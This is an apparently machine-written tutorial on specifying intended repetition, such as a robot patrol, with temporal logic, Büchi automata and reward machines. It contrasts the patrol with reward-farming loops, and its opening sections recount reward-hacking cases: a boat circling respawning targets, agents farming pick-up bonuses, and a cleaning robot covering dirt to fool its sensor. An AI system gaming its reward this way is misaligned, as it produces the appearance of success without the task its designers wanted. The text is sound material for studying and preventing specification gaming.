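# Specifying intended repetition with temporal logic and reward machines

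## Why is a patrol hard to tell from reward farming?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Most textbook tasks end, for example when a robot reaches an exit or a player wins a game. Some useful tasks have no end, such as that of a guard robot that should keep patrolling the rooms of a building. Writing a reward for such a task is difficult because one of the best-known failures of reinforcement learning is also a repetition, in which the agent finds a spot where points keep appearing and circles it for as long as it can.

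Designers can specify the repetition they want with two formal tools, linear temporal logic and reward machines. Linear temporal logic is a language for statements about endless sequences of events, such as "the robot visits room A again and again". A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards based on it.

### The patrol as a learning problem

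Our example is a robot in a ring-shaped corridor of 20 tiles. Rooms A, B, C and D take up one tile each and are five steps apart, so a full circuit takes 20 steps. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the definitions here, and its own example is an office grid with four marked locations of the same names. The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, here the tile it stands on. An *action* is a move it can make, which here means stepping clockwise, stepping anticlockwise or staying. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action the agent, here the robot, arrives in a new state and receives a *reward*, which is a number. A reward that comes k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the *discount factor*, a number above 0 and at most 1. The agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum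 of these discounted rewards. In a task that never ends, γ is normally slightly below 1, which keeps that sum finite.

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the state the robot leaves in the current step, the action it takes and the state it reaches. The obvious Markov reward for a patrol is one point for each entry into a room. A robot that walks the circuit then earns four points in 20 steps, while one that keeps stepping in and out of room A earns ten. With γ = 0.99 and a start one step short of A, the discounted total is about 20 points for the patrol and about 50 for stepping in and out of A, so a competent learner will do the latter.

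The patrol is an *intended cycle*, and the shuffle is a *farming loop*, meaning repeated behaviour that collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. The definitions above don't distinguish the two, because both are cycles through environment states that earn reward on every round and can go on forever.

On a bare ring, a designer can fix the reward by giving a point for entering a room clockwise and taking one away for leaving it anticlockwise. Shuffling back and forth then earns almost nothing, while a clockwise lap still earns four points. But this fix depends on the building's layout. Suppose the four rooms instead open off a single central tile. A full patrol is then four short trips, one into each room and back out. Under any Markov reward, each trip earns the same whatever came before it, so the patrol can never beat a robot that repeats the trip with the highest reward.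 To favour the patrol, the reward has to depend on which rooms the robot has already visited.

### Boats, bicycles and keys

The best-known farming loop comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats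 and went the wrong way.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the story in *AI Finds A Way*, among 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. They comment that the same reward would probably not have produced the circling if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. Points along a path are a reasonable incentive to follow it, but not if the points respawn. So a designer has to judge a reward function together with its environment. They also include a first-hand account of a similar loop in the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents were rewarded for damaging enemy units and their shields. One of the game's races has shields that regrow, so the agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again.

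Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they explain that they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, since it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest. In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back therefore give a net reward of 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat the pair until its total exceeds what it could get by reaching the goal.

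This kind of farming is easy to reproduce. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world where the task is to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. One control condition gave a fixed bonus for each event such as a pick-up, including repeats. In all 20 training runs, the agent farmed this bonus, averaging about 297 pick-ups per episode in a task that needs one. An agent has to put the key down before picking it up again, so 640 steps allow at most 320 pick-ups, and these agents can have done little else. The bonuses came to about 77 per episode, whereas finishing the task earns at most 1, so farming was not a mistake under the reward the agents were given.

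### What shaping guarantees

The bonus for riding towards the goal is an example of *reward shaping*, which gives an agent extra reward along the way to help it learn a task whose main reward comes late. DeepMind (2020) also treats the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward, one that changed the best policy. That reading assumes an underlying reward for finishing, but OpenAI's account describes only the score. The distinction matters because the classic remedy for bad shaping relies on a sound underlying reward.

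The remedy is a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance a higher number the closer the state lies to the goal. Then, on each step from s to s′, add to the ordinary reward the amount

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. The same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward; Klassen goes through the proof. An agent therefore cannot raise its return by looping to collect the shaping reward, even if single steps of the loop give a positive reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the conditions. The classical result covers discounted tasks that never end, and for tasks that do end, setting the potential to zero at every terminal state is enough. Conversely, among extra rewards that depend only on the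 transition, only the potential-based form preserves optimal policies for every environment and original reward.

The guarantee only preserves the best policies of the original reward, good or bad. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a cleaning robot on the readings of a cheap sensor that counts tiles without visible dirt, and used potential-based shaping to speed up the learning. The robot learned to put rugs over dirt, reaching a near-maximal sensor score while delivering nothing to the bin. That case involves no loop, but the same reasoning applies to the patrol. Adding potential-based shaping to the reward of one point per room entry leaves the shuffle at A's door optimal.

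The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and a learner may settle on a different policy, so it may farm reward even when finishing the task would earn more. Metoyer's main experiments used a bounded reward for relieving internal "needs", modelled loosely on hunger. An episode that left the task unsolved could earn at most 0.75 in total. In one setting, a later check of 200 layouts showed that finishing the task could earn more than 0.75 on every layout, but 18 of 20 runs in that setting ended in farming.

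### Rules against loops

A designer might simply penalise circling, as *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) does for agents that play the opening of the video game Pokémon Red. Early agents paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for movement. An agent now receives a small penalty once it has stood on the same tile more than three times in an episode, and a larger one after more than five. Other detectors flag repeated button patterns and returns to the same small area. The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 percent. Some decrease was almost certain, because the measure counts much the same thing as the penalty. Still, the rule is sensible enough in a game where progress means moving to new places.

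It would give absurd results if applied to the patrol. The robot would be penalised on every tile of the ring from its fourth lap onwards, and more heavily from its sixth. During the eleventh lap the episode would count as a "loop episode", defined as one with more than ten visits to a single position.

A similar rule exists for language-model agents, which work through tasks by calling software tools. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop when the agent repeats an earlier call with identical arguments and gets the same observation back. These loops waste steps rather than farm reward. Training against them cut the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3 to 6.1 percent for the model Qwen3-8B, with similar task success. A repeated observation adds nothing in the tasks they studied, but it does add information on a patrol. If a robot finds room A empty and looks again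 20 steps later with the same result, the action and observation are identical, but the second look establishes that the room is *still* empty, which is the purpose of the patrol.

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest rule against loops an exact mathematical form. It trains agents to gather evidence from a series of images, while an automatic checker scores their progress between 0 and 1. The paper calls a progress reward loop-neutral if it adds up to zero over every sequence of scores that returns to its starting value. It then proves that a reward is loop-neutral exactly when it can be written as the value assigned to the new score minus the value assigned to the old one. This property suits the task, since an agent that loses a piece of evidence and finds it again should not be rewarded twice. But the proof does not depend on images, so a designer could impose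 the same condition on the tiles of a corridor.

A rule that no loop of environment states may earn net reward also prevents the designer from rewarding the patrol. After 20 steps the robot is back in room A, in the same environment state as before, so a lap of the building is a loop and is worth exactly as much as standing still. If loops may earn net reward, the shuffle at A's door can earn it too, unless the designer finds some other way to exclude it. Tuning the penalty doesn't solve this problem, because the rule targets returning to the same place, which both the patrol and the shuffle do. Potential-based shaping doesn't solve it either. It can safely be added to a reward function that already rewards the patrol, but somebody has to write that function first.

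### Describing the loop that is wanted

To single out one loop among many, a designer needs terms for what happens along the way. A *proposition* is a named statement about the current moment that is either true or false, such as "the robot is in room A". The *labelling function* determines which propositions are true at each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as L: S × A × S → 2^P. It takes the old state, the action and the new state, and returns the propositions from the full list P that are true.

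Let P contain one proposition for each of the four rooms, where A means "the robot is in room A" and so on. The endless list of sets that a run produces is its *label sequence*. The patrol produces {A}, then four empty sets, then {B}, four more empty sets, {C}, and so on round the ring. The shuffle alternates between {A} and an empty set forever. Both runs are loops of environment states, but their label sequences are easy to tell apart because "B keeps turning up" holds on the patrol and fails on the shuffle. Temporal logic and reward machines both operate on label sequences and can take into account what came earlier, which a Markov reward on the robot's tiles cannot do.

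Temporal logic formulas and reward machines also depend only on the labels. Suppose each room's detector is a beacon that triggers at the doorway. A robot that brushes past four doorways then produces the label sequence of a perfect patrol without looking into any room. If the designer forgets to list room C, no formula over the remaining propositions can require a visit to it.

One question about temporal logic and reward machines is whether they separate intended cycles from farming loops, or whether an agent can still find a loop that fits the specification and defeats its purpose. The other is how designers express their intent. They no longer have to fit it into a single number per step, but they now have to put it into formulas, machine states and detectors, and they can get any of those wrong too.

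## How does temporal logic say that something must keep happening?

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed temporal logic as a way to reason about programs, including ones that, like the patrol, should never finish. Earlier work mostly counted a program as correct if it stopped with the right answer. That definition doesn't work for an operating system, which should not halt and is correct if it meets requirements like "every request eventually gets a response". Pnueli's logic had two temporal operators, G for "always" and F for "eventually". In *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980), Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues added U for "until" after finding that some responsiveness and fairness requirements needed it. Today's linear temporal logic (LTL) also has X for "next".

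### The operators

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole label sequence w₀, w₁, w₂, …, where wᵢ is the set of propositions that are true at step i. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give this grammar, in which a is any proposition:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The other symbols are abbreviations. "And" (∧) and "implies" (→) are defined from "not" (¬) and "or" (∨) in the usual way, F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ. Many papers write □ for G and ◇ for F.

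In the examples below, a letter stands for a step in the room with that name, and a dot stands for a step in the corridor. A proposition with no operator in front of it concerns only the first step, so the formula A holds on A · · … and fails on · A A ….

- X A requires A at the second step. It holds on · A · … and fails on A · · ….
- ¬C U B requires B at some step, and no C at any step before it. It holds on · A · B · C … and fails on · C · B …. It also fails if B never comes, even if C never comes either.
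- F A requires A at some step. It holds on · · · A · …, and also on A · · …, because the present counts as part of the future.
- G A requires A at every step, so it holds only on A A A ….

A formula holds at step i of a sequence if it holds on the part of the sequence that starts at step i. Operators can therefore be nested, and the order of nesting matters. GF A means that at every step, A is true at that step or a later one, so A is true infinitely often. FG A means that from some step onwards, A is always true.

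| Label sequence | F A | G A | GF A | FG A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A · · · … (one visit) | yes | no | no | no |
| A · A · A · … (shuffling at the door) | yes | no | yes | no |
| · · A A A … (walking in and staying) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A A A A … (never leaving) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Familiar reinforcement-learning tasks mostly use the other three forms. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses balancing a pole as G up, driving a car to a hilltop as F goal, and swinging up a pendulum and holding it there as FG up. A patrol needs GF, because the robot has to leave each room and come back. But GF A alone is a weak requirement, because a robot can satisfy it by stepping back and forth through A's door or by staying in room A forever.

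### Two formulas for the patrol

The unordered patrol requires every room to keep recurring:

GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C ∧ GF D

This formula is standard in robotics. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues derived 22 reusable templates from 245 mission requirements they gathered from robotics papers. Their "patrolling" template is the same conjunction, with one GF term per location. The pattern library in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) still translates "patrol" as GF of a location.

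A designer who also cares about the order of the rooms can add one rule per room:

- G(A → (¬C ∧ ¬D) U B)
- G(B → (¬D ∧ ¬A) U C)
- G(C → (¬A ∧ ¬B) U D)
- G(D → (¬B ∧ ¬C) U A)

Under the first rule, whenever the robot is in A, it must later reach B without entering C or D on the way. The table shows the rooms in the order the robot enters them, leaving out the corridor steps, and each pattern repeats forever.

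| Rooms entered | Unordered formula | Ordered formula |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D (clockwise laps) | holds | holds |
| A D C B (anticlockwise laps) | holds | fails: D comes before B |
| A B C D C B (up and back) | holds | fails: C follows D |
| A (the shuffle) | fails: no B, C or D | fails |
| A B | fails: no C or D | fails |
| A a hundred times, then B C D | holds | holds |

Once the ordering rules are in place, the four GF terms are needed only to exclude a robot that never enters a room. Each ordering rule uses U, which requires the robot to reach the next room eventually, so a single visit to any room commits it to endless laps. But a robot that never enters a room also satisfies all four ordering rules, because a rule about what follows a visit to A holds trivially if the robot never visits A. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives a classic example of leaving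 out such a requirement. A specification may forbid two processes from being in their critical sections (code that only one process may run at a time) at the same moment, but not require each process to get in eventually. A program in which neither process ever enters then meets the specification.

Order is also easy to get wrong in a formula that looks ordered. Menghi and colleagues take the instruction to visit a kitchen and then an office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot can satisfy this by going to the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. Adding ¬office U kitchen closes the gap. Their "sequenced patrolling" template nests F in the same way, and for our four rooms it reads:

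GF(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F D)))

Menghi and colleagues note that this formula does not stop the robot from visiting a later room before an earlier one. A robot doing anticlockwise laps, for example, satisfies it. The formula adds nothing to the unordered one, because if the robot keeps returning to all four rooms, every visit to A is eventually followed by a visit to B, then C, then D, regardless of what the robot does in between.

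As the last row of the table shows, the ordering rules let the robot enter A any number of times before moving on, because they forbid only C and D before B. The "strict ordered patrolling" template excludes this with rules of the form G(A → X(¬A U B)), meaning that after a step in A there is no further step in A until B. But the proposition A is true for as long as the robot is in the room, so a robot that stays in A for two steps breaks the rule. To allow pauses while keeping strict order, a designer needs a different proposition, such as "the robot has just entered A".

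### A machine that checks the formula

A formula describes an entire infinite sequence, but an agent experiences the sequence one step at a time. Büchi automata, which the mathematician Julius Richard Büchi introduced in 1962, represent conditions on the whole sequence in a form that can be tracked at each step. A Büchi automaton has a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each current state and label, and a set F of *accepting transitions*. It reads the labels in order and accepts the sequence if its run takes transitions from F infinitely often. Some papers mark states as accepting instead, but the automata can express the same conditions either way.

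An automaton for GF A needs only one state. That state has an accepting loop for steps where A holds and a non-accepting loop for all other steps.

A single state no longer works for GF A ∧ GF B. If both the A loop and the B loop are accepting, the automaton accepts the shuffle at A's door, because it now checks only that A *or* B keeps recurring. It has to remember which room it has already seen. So we use two states, one that waits for A and one that waits for B, and make only the transition back to the first state accepting. The full patrol needs four:

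1. State 1 waits for A. On A it moves to state 2.
2. State 2 waits for B. On B it moves to state 3.
3. State 3 waits for C. On C it moves to state 4.
4. State 4 waits for D. On D it moves back to state 1, and this transition is accepting.

On any other label the automaton stays where it is. If all four rooms keep recurring, the room it is waiting for always arrives, so the counter goes round forever and the automaton accepts. If some room stops recurring, the counter eventually gets stuck waiting for it. (A reward machine for the patrol can use the same four states.)

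The counter checks off the rooms in a fixed order, but the robot need not visit them in that order. On clockwise laps the counter closes once per lap, every 20 steps. On anticlockwise laps the robot passes D and C before reaching B, the next room on the counter's list, then passes A and D before reaching C, so the counter closes once every three laps. The automaton accepts both because acceptance depends only on whether the closing transition recurs, not on how often.

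Manna and Pnueli carry out the same construction within temporal logic. They combine GF p ∧ GF q into a single statement that one event happens infinitely often. The event is that q is true now and p was true at some earlier step, with no q in between. This happens roughly when a two-state counter completes a cycle.

An automaton for the ordered patrol has to track the last room the robot entered. It has one state for each of the four rooms, a starting state used before the first visit, and a dead state that it can never leave. If the last room was A, entering B leads to the state for B, while entering C or D leads to the dead state. The accepting transition is the one from D to A.

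### Joining the machine to the building

The automaton by itself only watches. To plan with it, or to train an agent on it, we combine it with the environment into a *product*, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the robot takes action a in state s, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability T(s, a)(s′) and the automaton reads the label of that step. The probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is therefore

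T(s, a)(s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Hahn and colleagues give the same definition but put the labels on states instead of steps. For the ring corridor, 20 tiles and four counter states make 80 pairs. The robot can reach 76 of them from its start. The other four would place the robot in the room it must visit next, which is impossible because the counter advances as soon as the robot enters that room.

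In the product, the patrol and the shuffle are no longer the same kind of loop, because only the patrol takes the accepting transition. A clockwise lap passes through all four counter states, while the shuffle at A's door alternates between two pairs, both with B as the counter's next target.

The product also gives the agent the memory it needs. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which the policy chooses its action based on the current environment state and automaton state. In the layout where all four rooms open off one central tile, a policy that depends only on the tile must choose among the rooms with the same probabilities on every return to the centre. Picking a room at random each time satisfies the unordered formula with probability 1, but eventually violates the ordered one. A policy that also depends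 on the counter can satisfy both by going to whichever room advances the counter.

The measure of a policy is now its *satisfaction probability*, the chance that its endless run satisfies the formula. Hahn and colleagues stress how different this is from counting rewards. A policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps is better than one that has a one-half chance of taking an accepting transition at every step and a one-half chance of never taking one.

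Computing the best possible satisfaction probability relies on *end components*. An end component is a set of product states, with some of the actions available in each, such that these actions never lead out of the set and let the agent get from any state in it to any other. An agent that enters an end component can stay there forever and, with probability 1, take each of the component's actions infinitely often. Under any policy, the agent's run ends up in some end component with probability 1. So the agent can satisfy the formula from inside any end component that contains an accepting transition, and the best satisfaction probability is the highest probability of reaching such a component. The 76 reachable states of the ring form such a component, so the best probability there is 1. The two pairs of the shuffle form a smaller end component with no accepting transition.

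Now suppose that each time the robot visits room D, there is a 1 percent chance that the door jams and traps it permanently. A robot that keeps visiting D will eventually be trapped, with probability 1, and one that stops visiting D violates GF D, so every policy has satisfaction probability 0. A robot that completes about a hundred laps before getting trapped scores the same as one that never moves. If the door could jam only on the first visit, the best value would be 0.99. Satisfaction probability is very sensitive to risks that recur on every lap, because an endless patrol faces them infinitely often.

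### Formulas that need a guess

The four-state counter is *deterministic*, meaning that each combination of state and label leads to exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every LTL formula. The standard example of one they can't express is FG A, which is true if the guard eventually stays in room A forever.

Suppose a deterministic automaton accepted exactly the sequences that satisfy FG A. If it reads A at every step, it must take an accepting transition after finitely many steps. Suppose it then reads one corridor step, followed by A forever. This sequence still satisfies FG A, so the automaton must take another accepting transition finitely many steps after the corridor step. Repeating this, with a corridor step after each new accepting transition, produces a sequence with infinitely many corridor steps, which violates FG A. But the automaton takes infinitely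 many accepting transitions on this sequence and so accepts it. Therefore, no such automaton exists.

A *nondeterministic* automaton, which may have several possible next states, can recognize FG A by guessing when A will hold from then on. It stays in a first state, whatever the label, until it makes this guess. Then it moves to a second state, where every step with A is accepting and any other step ends the run. The automaton accepts a sequence if at least one possible guess leads to an accepting run.

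When the environment involves chance, guessing is a problem because the right guess may depend on events that haven't happened yet, and the agent has to act without knowing them. *Limit-deterministic* Büchi automata restrict the guessing. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) defines them as automata whose states fall into two parts, where the only guess is a jump from the first part to the second. All accepting states are in the second part, which is deterministic. The automaton for FG A above already has this shape. In the product, the jump becomes one more action for the agent to choose. If the agent jumps too early and the robot then leaves A, the run can't be accepted. Waiting does no harm, so the agent can jump once it is able to stay in A.

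*From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) traces limit-deterministic automata to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, who wanted to check whether a system with random behaviour satisfies a formula with probability 1. Fully nondeterministic automata did not work for this, and deterministic Büchi automata could not express enough. Every LTL formula can now be translated automatically into a limit-deterministic automaton. Not every such automaton is safe to use in a product, because the jump may still depend on future chance events. Hahn and colleagues therefore use a translation for which the best policy in the product is also the best for the original formula.

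The main alternative is the deterministic Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ), and a run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it takes transitions from Gᵢ infinitely often and those from Bᵢ only finitely often. These automata cover all of LTL without guessing. However, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) avoids them because their size can grow doubly exponentially, which makes the product larger. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also cites the complexity of their acceptance condition as a drawback. Both patrol formulas have small deterministic Büchi automata, so neither needs a Rabin automaton.

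### What finite evidence can settle

Manna and Pnueli sort temporal properties by how they relate to finite stretches of behaviour. Pick a set of finite sequences to count as good, for instance those whose last step is in room A. An endless sequence has infinitely many finite beginnings, and there are four natural things to require of them:

- A *safety* property requires every beginning to be good. With the example set, this is G A.
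- A *guarantee* property requires at least one good beginning, which here means F A.
- A *recurrence* property requires infinitely many, which gives GF A.
- A *persistence* property requires all beginnings to be good from some point on, and this is FG A.

Recurrence and persistence are the larger classes, and each contains all the safety and guarantee properties. Together they can express every LTL formula as a conjunction of terms of the form GF p ∨ FG q, where p and q may refer to the past. The recurrence properties in LTL are exactly the ones that a deterministic Büchi automaton can check, which is why the patrol needed no guessing. Recurrence properties are also common in practice. When Spot, a software toolkit for temporal logic, classifies a well-known collection of 55 specification patterns by their narrowest class, 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties, and only one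 is a persistence property.

A finite stretch of behaviour can settle some of these properties. One step outside room A permanently violates G A, and one step inside it permanently satisfies F A. No finite stretch can settle GF A, because any finite label sequence can still be continued in a way that satisfies the formula, with the robot staying in room A forever, or in a way that violates it, with the robot staying in the corridor forever. A robot that has patrolled without fault for ten years may still turn out to violate the formula. GF A also allows the gaps between visits to keep growing. Pnueli had deliberately set aside questions of timing, such as whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. Yang and colleagues prove that dependence on the infinite future also limits what a learner can guarantee.

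The ordered patrol combines two kinds of requirement. "No C or D until B" means that the robot must not visit C or D before B, and that it must eventually visit B. The first requirement is a safety property, so a log of the robot going straight from A to D is enough to prove a violation. The second is not a safety property, so a log in which the robot has been on its way to B for a month doesn't prove a violation, because the robot could still get there.

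Unlike a log, a description of the robot and the building can be enough to determine whether the robot will patrol forever. Given the policy and the environment's transition probabilities, one can build the product, find its end components and compute the exact probability that it will. A reinforcement learner starts without those transition probabilities and can only estimate them from finite stretches of behaviour.

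## How does a reward machine encode a patrol?

The four-state counter that checks the patrol formula becomes a reward machine once the designer replaces the accepting mark on the closing transition with a numerical reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, where a patrol of A, B, C and D is one of the first examples. They reasoned that since somebody has to program the reward function anyway, there is little point in hiding its structure from the agent.

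The definition below follows the 2022 journal version by Toro Icarte and colleagues. A reward machine has five parts, ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the state the machine starts in.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task. For a task that never ends, F is empty.
- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F gives the next machine state for each current machine state and label.
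- δᵣ determines the reward. In a *simple* reward machine it is a number that depends on the machine state and the label, δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ. In the general form, each machine state has its own reward function over environment steps (s, a, s′).

A reward machine with only one state gives an ordinary Markov reward. With more states, the same step in the building can earn different rewards at different times.

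### One lap of the ring

The patrol machine is a simple reward machine with the counter's four states and transitions. State 1 waits for A, state 2 for B, state 3 for C and state 4 for D. The transition from state 4 back to state 1 gives a reward of 1, and every other transition gives 0.

Suppose the robot starts one step short of A and walks clockwise round the 20-tile corridor.

| Step | Label | Machine state | Reward |
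|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A} | 1 → 2 | 0 |
| 2–5 | empty | stays in 2 | 0 |
| 6 | {B} | 2 → 3 | 0 |
| 7–10 | empty | stays in 3 | 0 |
| 11 | {C} | 3 → 4 | 0 |
| 12–15 | empty | stays in 4 | 0 |
| 16 | {D} | 4 → 1 | 1 |
| 17–20 | empty | stays in 1 | 0 |

At step 21 the robot enters A again and the trace repeats, so the patrol earns one point every 20 steps. This machine is now a standard example. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), for instance, uses it to explain how to infer a reward machine from an agent's behaviour.

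### What the ring ignores

Only a visit to the awaited room changes the machine's state. If the robot walks anticlockwise, the machine, like the Büchi counter, completes its cycle of states only once every three circuits, so the robot earns one point every 60 steps.

The anticlockwise robot therefore earns a third of the clockwise robot's reward per circuit. With γ = 0.99, and each robot starting one step short of A in its own direction, the discounted totals are about 1.4 for the anticlockwise robot and 4.7 for the clockwise one. Both robots satisfy the unordered formula, which, unlike the machine, gives the agent no reason to complete the ring quickly.

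The machine doesn't forbid the anticlockwise walk, though. That walk earns little reward only because of where the rooms are. If the builder had swapped B and C, making the clockwise order A, C, B, D, the fastest way to close the ring would take 30 steps: ten from A to B, five back to C, ten to D and five to A. The robot would have to pass through C or D on its way from A to B, but it would still collect the full point.

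A designer can forbid wrong-order visits by adding a dead state like the one in the automaton for the ordered patrol, with a reward of 0 on every label. In state 2, for example, a step in C or D then leads to the dead state, while a further step in A leaves the machine in state 2. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same kind of state in a coffee-delivery task, where the machine enters it if the robot steps on a decoration.

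With this edit, the anticlockwise robot reaches the dead state at the second room it enters and never receives a reward. State 1 serves both as the start and as the state after D, so if the robot might pass B or C before its first visit to A, the designer needs a separate starting state that allows this.

The edit can also be too strict. In the building with B and C swapped, no robot can walk from A to B without entering C or D, so every policy earns 0. The robot also cannot recover from a single mistake. A milder version sends the machine back to state 1 after a wrong-order visit, so the robot loses the current lap but can start another. Each rewarded lap is then in order, but the ordered formula can still fail because it also applies to the laps that earned nothing.

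### Learning from steps that did not happen

As with a Büchi automaton, the agent learns on the product, whose states here are pairs (s, u) of a tile and a machine state. The reward is Markov again on these pairs, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm applies.

One such algorithm is *Q-learning*. It keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in the pair (s, u) and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step that gives reward r and leads to (s′, u′), it updates the estimate:

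q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a) ]

The maximum is over the next action a′, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the estimate. In a finite problem like the corridor, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair.

Learning the patrol may take a long time, because all rewards are 0 until the robot happens to visit A, B, C and D in that order. If the robot reaches D when the reward machine requires B next, it learns only that D is not useful at that point.

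Toro Icarte and colleagues get more out of each step with *counterfactual experiences for reward machines*, or CRM. The learner knows the machine, so it can work out what the same step would have earned in every other machine state. Suppose the robot steps from the corridor into D while the machine is in state 2. CRM produces four experiences from this one step:

| Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
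|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (what happened) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The learner runs the update on all four. So the first time the robot enters D, it learns that entering D in state 4 earns a point, even if it has never been to A, B or C. Later steps near D carry that value back to the neighbouring tiles, and eventually to state 3.

The invented experiences are accurate because the machine only tracks progress and assigns rewards. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) states the condition that machine states do not affect the transition dynamics, so an observed step is a valid sample for all of them. The robot moves from one corridor tile to the next with the same probabilities whichever room the machine requires. Q-learning with CRM therefore keeps its convergence guarantee. CRM requires an *off-policy* algorithm, one that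 can learn from experience its current policy did not produce.

CRM also reduces the drawback of the dead state. An ordinary learner that enters it learns nothing more about the patrol until the episode restarts. With CRM, every further step still updates the estimates for the four live states, as long as the episode continues.

The price is extra computation, because each step now triggers one update per machine state. On a single delivery task in their office grid, the average run took 11.9 seconds with CRM and 2.5 seconds without it. (The machine can also supply potential-based shaping, which helped CRM in the grid worlds but not in the continuous tasks.)

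Theoretical results also support using the machine's structure in endless tasks. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) measure success by average reward per step, so the clockwise patrol scores 1/20 and the anticlockwise one 1/60. They bound a learner's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. For a standard algorithm that treats the product of environment and machine as one big problem, the bound grows with the square root of the number of environment states multiplied by the number of machine states. Their own algorithm learns the environment and the machine separately, and one version replaces the multiplied state counts under the root with the sum of a term for the environment and a term for the machine.

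### Laps on a simulated cheetah

The office-grid experiments include the patrol but provide little evidence about repetition. In the 2018 tests, Toro Icarte and colleagues ended the patrol when the robot reached D, so the agents learned to do one lap. Their closest experiment to an endless patrol appears in the journal version and uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The agent chooses how much force to apply to each joint at every step, so it has to learn how to run as well as where to go.

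The task was to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible in 1,000 steps. The reward machine had a loop and no terminal states, and it gave a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap. The agent also received a small penalty for using large forces. That penalty depends on the agent's actions and not just on the labels, so this task needs the general form of the machine.

All the methods used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. Averaged over 20 runs, DDPG with CRM completed about 9 laps per episode by the end of training, and a hierarchical method completed about 6. Plain DDPG learned on the same product and had access to the machine's state, but it did not use the counterfactual experiences. After 30 million steps, over three days of computation, it still did no better than a random policy.

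The plain learner's memory gave it the information it needed to run laps, but it had to complete a lap by accident before it could learn that laps earned reward. With CRM, the agent still learns something useful when it reaches one end of the track while the reward machine's current state requires the other end.

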